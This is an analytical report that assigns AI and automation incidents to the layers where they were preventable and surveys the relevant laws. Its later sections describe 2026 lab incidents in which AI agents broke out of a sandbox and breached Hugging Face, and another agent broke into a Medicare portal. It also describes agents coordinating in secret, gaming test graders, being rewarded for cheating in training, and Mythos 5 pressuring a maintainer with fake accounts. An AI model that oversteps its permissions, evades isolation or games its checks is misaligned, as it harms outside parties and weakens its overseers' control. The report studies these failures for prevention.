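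Williams sued the city of Detroit, alleging that a detective had left important facts out of the application for an arrest warrant, and that the city had no policy on face recognition and hadn't trained its officers in the technology's risks, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a page by the ACLU, which represented him. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city admitted no liability, so the settlement shows which controls the police could adopt but isn't a court's finding about what caused the arrest.

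The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes new rules on police use of face recognition, which the court can enforce for four years. Police may search for a face only when investigating certain violent crimes or the most serious kind of home invasion, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would no longer qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. Officers can't arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up, and they need an independent reason before they hold the line-up.

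The restriction on line-ups matters because a line-up after a match mostly repeats the evidence from the match, though it looks like new evidence. In a fair line-up of six people, a witness who guesses will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. If software chose the suspect for resembling the person on the video, the witness is much more likely to pick them because of the same resemblance. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and traces every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to it.

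A more accurate model would make false matches rarer, but searching a large database creates many chances for error. Suppose the software wrongly accepts one stranger in a million, and the police search a million photos that don't include the culprit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A model with a tenth of the error rate would lower that to about 10%. Detroit's police must now state in every report on a lead that if the culprit's photo isn't in the database, any result is false.

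The working rule assigns the arrest to the police department's process. Software that rejected poor images might have stopped the search, but clear images can produce false matches too. Warnings in the interface seem too weak. In a letter about Maryland's police rules, the ACLU of Maryland points out that in most known US cases, officers arrested an innocent person after being warned not to rely on a match. Metro Times reports that Detroit police wrongly arrested two other people under policies that treated a match only as a tip. The 2024 rules are more promising because they specify what officers must find before an arrest, but they will work only if supervisors refuse weak requests.

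### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed an IT system that automatically penalised jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, an earlier welfare scheme. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed that Deloitte's staff had used a generative AI model. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

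No inquiry has examined how the errors got through, but the missing check was the one lawyers skipped when they filed invented court citations, which is to compare references with their sources. By 2025, a firm could have used software to look up each reference and search each judgment for the words quoted from it. The main code is therefore tooling, and Deloitte's review of the draft is the last qualifying layer. Deloitte was responsible for both, so choosing between them doesn't change who could have prevented the errors. A better model would have invented fewer references, but Deloitte would still have needed to check every reference, because a reader can't recognise an invented one by its style.

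### Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to decide that people on benefits owed the Australian government money. This was automated decision-making, which the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* defines as using computer systems to automate all or part of an administrative decision. It is doubtful that the scheme meets the OECD's definition of AI, but AIAAIC also covers ordinary algorithms, so collections of "AI incidents" can include systems like it.

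The Department of Human Services compared the yearly income in tax records with the income people had declared each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the income the employer had reported evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and correctly declared no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

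Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, asking employers for details where necessary. The scheme was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff involvement as possible, according to the official findings reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through its online system.

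The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 also noted that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

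Robodebt relied on yearly income totals, which don't record when somebody earned the money. A sophisticated model might have guessed the timing from work patterns and produced fewer false debts, but the law required the actual amounts. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee. That comparison is too lenient on the scheme, because a better-qualified employee with the same data would also have failed.

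The main code for Robodebt is the government's own process. Software that blocked debts based only on income averaging would have prevented the harm, but it would also have removed the scheme's main method. The control therefore had to be a decision not to automate the judgement in this way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal.

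A rule requiring disclosure would probably have been enough to stop Robodebt. This isn't certain, because the minister for social services had seen the February briefing and approved further work on the plan. But after disclosure, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their benefits, and the commission expected strong opposition to such a change.

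### When people complained

Complaints procedures can prevent a harm from being repeated once the first people affected have reported it. Robodebt began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by December newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister and explained why income averaging produced errors. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The government continued to raise debts by averaging alone until November 2019.

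Several outside checks could have stopped Robodebt sooner. Many people appealed to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-level decisions rejected income averaging. But the government did not change the scheme as a result. The Royal Commission later recommended a system for bringing significant rulings to the department head's attention.

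The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. The Commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct but didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

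In a much smaller dispute, Air Canada acknowledged a customer's complaint but left the harm in place. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt applied in time and Air Canada refused the discount.

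In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still wouldn't refund the difference, although it says it offered a C$200 coupon. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the extra cost of the flights.

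Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the wrong answer may have been a fixed reply written by an employee, in which case a better model would have made no difference. If a model generated the answer, a better one would have made fewer such mistakes, but it would still have needed the airline's current policy.

Showing customers the approved text from the policy page would have worked for either kind of chatbot, so the main code is tooling. The last qualifying layer is Air Canada's handling of complaints, because the airline could have paid the refund as soon as its employee confirmed the mistake. That wouldn't have corrected the chatbot's answer, but it would have spared Moffatt the financial loss.

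### Does "organisational failure" explain anything?

A reviewer can call almost any accident an organisational failure, because somebody at the organisation could always have done something differently, and a label that fits every case explains nothing. The Uber investigation is open to this criticism. The NTSB attributed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision to an "inadequate safety culture", but most companies' safety cultures will look inadequate after a death.

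The working rule requires reviewers to name the missing procedure, identify who could have adopted it, and give evidence that it was available at the time.

| Case | Missing procedure | Who could have adopted it | Evidence that it was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Regularly review footage of every operator | Uber | The cameras were already in the cars |
| Williams's arrest | Require independent evidence before an arrest | Detroit police | Police already used witnesses, phone records and DNA |
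| Deloitte report | Look up every reference before delivery | Deloitte | Readers could look them up after publication |
| Robodebt | Send legal advice to Cabinet with the proposal | Australian government | Its lawyers had written the advice in 2014 |
| Air Canada chatbot | Refund customers when staff confirm a wrong answer | Air Canada | An employee had confirmed this one |

Each entry in the table is specific enough that it could be wrong, whereas "organisational failure" is too vague to test. For example, reviewing old footage wouldn't have caught the Uber operator if she had never used her phone at work before that night. The NTSB found no sign that Uber had reviewed any footage of her before the crash, so this entry is less certain than the one about Volvo's brakes. A second person in the car would probably have been a more reliable safeguard.

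"Safety culture" can still be useful if investigators look for lapses that had nothing to do with the accident. Uber's policy required operators to take drug tests before they were hired, at random and after a crash. This operator had never taken one, and nobody asked her to take one after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene. Investigators found no evidence that drugs had impaired her, so the missing tests didn't cause the crash. But they show that Uber's procedures were failing more generally, which an investigator could have discovered before anyone died.

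A procedure also has to work on the people it is meant to restrain. Robodebt's officials had to answer to ministers, lawyers and an Ombudsman, but two officials got around those checks by misleading people. The Royal Commission therefore recommended legally requiring public servants to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman power to obtain information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and expects these changes to be enough to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct.

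## Where were the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories preventable?

In most of the cases so far, knowing which organisation could have acted helped to identify the layer. That seldom works for incidents inside AI laboratories, because a company testing its own model on its own computers controls all six layers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had attacked or misused other organisations' systems during tests or internal work. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar disclosure about models it was testing. Most of the evidence comes from these organisations' own reports, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

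### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a particular flaw and has to exploit that flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. It left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal-only research model that OpenAI had trained to persist with hard problems and collaborate with other agents.

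According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Redwood Research in the web version of the report, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part. In their written reasoning,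 the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the other agents.

Most of the agents wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check, which METR believes OpenAI had never built.

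Some of the tasks were also impossible, as ExploitGym's creators had suspected. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case that OpenAI found afterwards, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, probing parts of the computer system unrelated to the task also became more common.

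### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

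On 5 July, after the software service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, repaired the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the incident response still hadn't understood the significance of the message board, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine activity. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after another internal alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

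### Coding the Hugging Face breach

Under the working rule, the breach was clearly preventable at the tooling layer. Afterward, OpenAI removed the software service from the test environment and cut off outbound traffic. It now also requires two independent layers of network isolation for risky work. Nobody at OpenAI knew which flaws the agents would use, but a second barrier can work even if nobody knows how the first will fail. OpenAI was also testing the models' ability to exploit flaws, and by 5 July the models had already done so inside its own network.

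The system prompt is a weaker candidate. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave a model the system prompt and surrounding software from one of its products instead of the sparse prompts it uses in research. Attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. Because the prompt and software layers changed together, the result doesn't show how much the prompt alone would have helped. In the rebuild of the incident's first step, most agents broke a rule against messaging one another.

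Even a 99% reduction might not have been enough with so many agents running. Applied evenly, it would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. A smaller group might have failed, because METR found that agents on the board achieved things together that they probably couldn't have alone. But one agent both found the first working credentials and designed the first successful exploit.

The main code is therefore tooling, and the last qualifying layer is OpenAI's process. Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had kept it stopped until the isolation was sound. The short stop in early July was not enough, because repairing the known flaws kept the agents off the internet for only about two days.

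OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. An alert also has to lead to action, and the June alert didn't. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

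The independent investigation can't confirm most of this coding. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators under the same title, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them.

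### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website while doing ordinary research. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released in Australia's parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, the internal agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

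The agent bypassed repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, but nobody has found that it reached personal information. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so its conduct is harder to blame on the task than that of the ExploitGym agents.

The agent needed to read about medical spending online, so a closed sandbox would have made it useless. But OpenAI could have let it read stored copies of web pages, or blocked any request that did more than fetch a public page. OpenAI already had a service for controlled web access, though other agents had used that service in May to create files and programs on Hugging Face. Stricter controls were therefore feasible, and the May activity made the harm foreseeable, so tooling is the earliest layer that qualifies.

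Tooling is also the last qualifying layer. The breach seems to have taken an hour or less, so staff would have had very little time to react even if OpenAI had met its new goal of sending alerts within 30 minutes. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have prevented the breach by fixing the flaw the agent exploited. But it neither built nor used the agent, so it controlled none of the six layers.

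OpenAI's procedures matter more for how the breach was disclosed. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but the company didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

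The flaw had been open for 83 days when OpenAI reported it, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of them. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

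### Anthropic's tests with an outside partner

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were attempting a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was still connected to the internet.

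A later, much larger search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's September assessment found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This makes the models' conduct easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents, because the exercise called for attacking a practice target. It also means better instructions might have helped. But the simplest control was to disconnect the environment from the internet, and either company could have tested this beforehand by trying to load an outside website. The main code is tooling, and the last qualifying layer is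 the two companies' process for agreeing on and checking the setup.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute's test casts doubt on that excuse. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's account quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

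Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The AI Incident Database would normally class this as near harm.

The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, but when asked separately, the model often acknowledged that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own October assessment.

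The replay works as a matched control for one possible safeguard, a clearer instruction about the target's identity, and suggests that this safeguard would have failed. A different instruction, such as a complete ban on contacting anyone outside the exercise, might have worked better.

Anthropic and the institute were responsible for different layers. Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute ran the test with live internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The institute is now building finer network controls and real-time monitoring. Because network controls were feasible in July, the incident's main code is tooling. The last qualifying layer is the institute's supervision of its tests, since it detected the problem on 28 July, after agents had acted in 10 runs.

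### Real websites and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

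In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released in 2025, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the investigators' time. Fortune reported in October that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip is a tooling case because a model that only has to read a website doesn't need permission to submit forms on it. Tooling is also the last qualifying layer, because a form takes seconds to submit and a supervisor would probably have seen it too late. If a small model from the previous year could submit a false tip, laboratories can't limit strict isolation to their newest and most capable systems.

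The table compares how each test or task was connected to the outside world and how the organisation running it found the problem.

| Incident | Internet access | How the operator found out | Earliest layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Alerts before and after the breach | Tooling | OpenAI's process |
| Medicare portal | Available for research | Review of old runs, within 54 days | Tooling | Tooling |
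| Anthropic's partner tests | Left on by mistake | Review of old runs | Tooling | Anthropic's and Irregular's process |
| UK institute's test | Left on deliberately | Detected on 28 July | Tooling | The institute's process |
| Police tip | Available | About two months later | Tooling | Tooling |

### Later disclosures

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. A month later it disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The total was then 19, most of them from May or June.

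OpenAI finds many of these cases by searching old records and has had less time to find the recent ones, so those dates don't show that its controls had solved the problem by July. If the Medicare delay is typical, incidents from the late summer would still have been emerging in the autumn.

### Is it a problem of isolation or of training?

Tooling is the main code for all five cases, but many people who follow AI safety would object that fixing tooling treats a symptom, because stronger restrictions don't remove an agent's tendency to look for ways around them. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger thezvi argues that better infrastructure won't be enough as models improve and that developers need to fix training, though he adds, "We do not know how to do that."

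If he is right that nobody knows how, training fails the working rule's feasibility test for now, but he is too pessimistic about partial fixes. OpenAI had rewarded cheating in training, and it could have looked for this earlier, since it had studied the problem for about a decade. Many of the training methods it has since applied more widely were in development before the incident. It is much less clear that they would have worked well enough to prevent the breach, given how many agents were running.

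The differences between models are the best evidence that training matters, but they are hard to measure. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face incident, although Sol and the research model were comparable in scale. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions in the UK test. Both figures are shares of a total, not rates per run. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up 5% of the agents OpenAI launched, it would have been just as prone to this behaviour as the research model. A fair comparison needs the number of runs for each model, with the same tasks and working time.

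In the replayed UK scenario, where the conditions were more alike, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model treats its situation as real.

A model's behaviour also depends on what it finds in the test environment. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model regained administrator control of the software service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Better training might have stopped them from using it, and a thorough clean-up would have removed it beforehand.

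A better test of the role of training would compare a version of the research model that was rewarded for cheating in training with one that wasn't, running both in the same leaky but harmless copy of the environment. OpenAI has shut down the original model and locked away its weights, which is sensible containment but makes the experiment harder. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and deployment conditions led to the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

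A laboratory can work on both layers at once. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had given a limited group access to another long-running model, which sometimes tried to escape its sandbox when it reached the sandbox's limits. According to a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI noticed this because it was monitoring the deployment, and it paused access. It then changed the training, because the model had been losing track of instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI later restored access. Because it made these changes together, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed.

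Isolation is easiest to justify when a laboratory doesn't yet know how its model behaves, which is the usual reason for testing it. It also protects against every version of the model, including ones whose training went wrong unnoticed. It protects less as models get better at finding flaws, and it is of little use for work that requires the live internet. Preventing incidents in that work depends more on training, as it would have for an agent researching Medicare spending with unrestricted access.

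### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 a check at the post-training layer did work. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

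In 2025, OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update because other results looked good, but this time it accepted a delay to a major product. The delay seems to have lasted weeks rather than years, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody can know how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused.

A release check could not have protected Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible for that breach was never intended for release, and the breach happened during the kind of testing that informs release decisions. Release checks protect customers and the people their agents deal with, but preventing harms like this one requires checks before testing begins, when a laboratory decides what a new model may connect to.

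## Which of these incidents would present laws have reached?

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. A law can reach an incident in three ways: it can require a control beforehand, require a report, or let victims claim compensation afterwards. AI laws do little of this for most of the incidents in the preceding sections, though older laws on cars, consumers and court filings cover several of them.

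### Laws on models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must generally document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

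SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish basic facts about each model when they release it.

"Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

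The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so SB 53 did apply to OpenAI's tests in 2026. But it left OpenAI to decide how much isolation the tests needed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that in February accused OpenAI of breaking the law, described the law's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", according to Fortune (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends this approach on the grounds that companies hold most of the expertise. The state trusts them to design safeguards, collects evidence on how well these work, and can write stricter rules later.

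New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, but it allows less time to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules, which California's agency lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models aren't frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

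Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, but its framework duty doesn't start until January 2028. From then on, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Such an audit could test whether staff follow the company's own procedures for responding to alerts, which mattered in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

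### Laws on particular uses

The EU Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and deployers will have to carry out that oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules would be relevant to a European version of Robert Williams's arrest, because face recognition by police is a high-risk use. Decisions on benefits are too, but the rules would apply to a European Robodebt only if its arithmetic counted as AI.

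The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The EU ban can prevent the images from being made, while the American law requires removal only after someone has published them.

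California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover one like Air Canada's. It probably covers ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship, although OpenAI could dispute that.

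Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI used in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start to 30 June 2026. None of the cases below depends on that law, because none happened in Colorado.

Older laws can apply to AI even though they don't mention it. Under US vehicle-safety law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it for free, as Tesla did in its Autopilot recall. Consumer law prohibits companies from misleading customers, and a central allegation in the state suits against OpenAI is that it did so.

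Product-liability law lets injured people sue over defective products, but American courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's suicide. In the EU, a revised directive expressly treats software as a product, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

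### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees the California and New York laws as prime targets. But the order doesn't override either law. That would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

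In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June a Republican and a Democrat released a draft Great American AI Act, which would allow pre-emption of state laws for three years (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that no pre-emption law can pass without support from both parties. In September the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. New York has opened registration for large developers.

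Federal pressure has already affected some states without a new federal law. Tennessee lawmakers gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, and opponents of a Missouri liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the administration has let states go ahead with child-protection rules for companion chatbots. SB 243 therefore looks safer from preemption than SB 53, although a future act of Congress might not make the same distinction.

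### Sixteen incidents and the law

The table lists the layers assigned to each incident at the time and the party that controlled the earliest layer. The final column shows how the law of early December 2026 would apply to the same event in the same place. These cases were chosen because they are well documented, so the totals do not estimate rates across all incidents.

| Incident | Earliest layer | Last layer | Party in control | Law that would now reach it |
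|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Pretraining | Pretraining | LAION | Criminal law on such images |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Post-training | OpenAI's release process | OpenAI | Possibly EU model duties or consumer law |
| Replies alleged in *Raine* | Post-training | Unsettled | OpenAI | Probably SB 243; product liability if the courts accept it |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | System prompt | xAI's process | xAI | No clear AI duty; EU platform law for illegal posts |
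| Replit deletion | Tooling | Interface | Replit | Contract law |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Tooling | Complaints handling | Air Canada | Law on negligent misstatements |
| Grok's image editor | Tooling | X's process | X and xAI | Probably the EU ban; US removal duty |
| Uber crash | Tooling | Uber's supervision | Uber | Crash reporting; negligence |
| Hugging Face breach | Tooling | OpenAI's process | OpenAI | SB 53's framework duty; probably EU model duties |
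| Medicare portal | Tooling | Tooling | OpenAI | SB 53's framework duty at most |
| UK institute's test | Tooling | The institute's process | UK AI Security Institute | No AI law |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | Interface | Interface | OpenAI | Privacy and consumer law |
| Tesla Autopilot crashes | Interface | Interface | Tesla | Vehicle-safety law |
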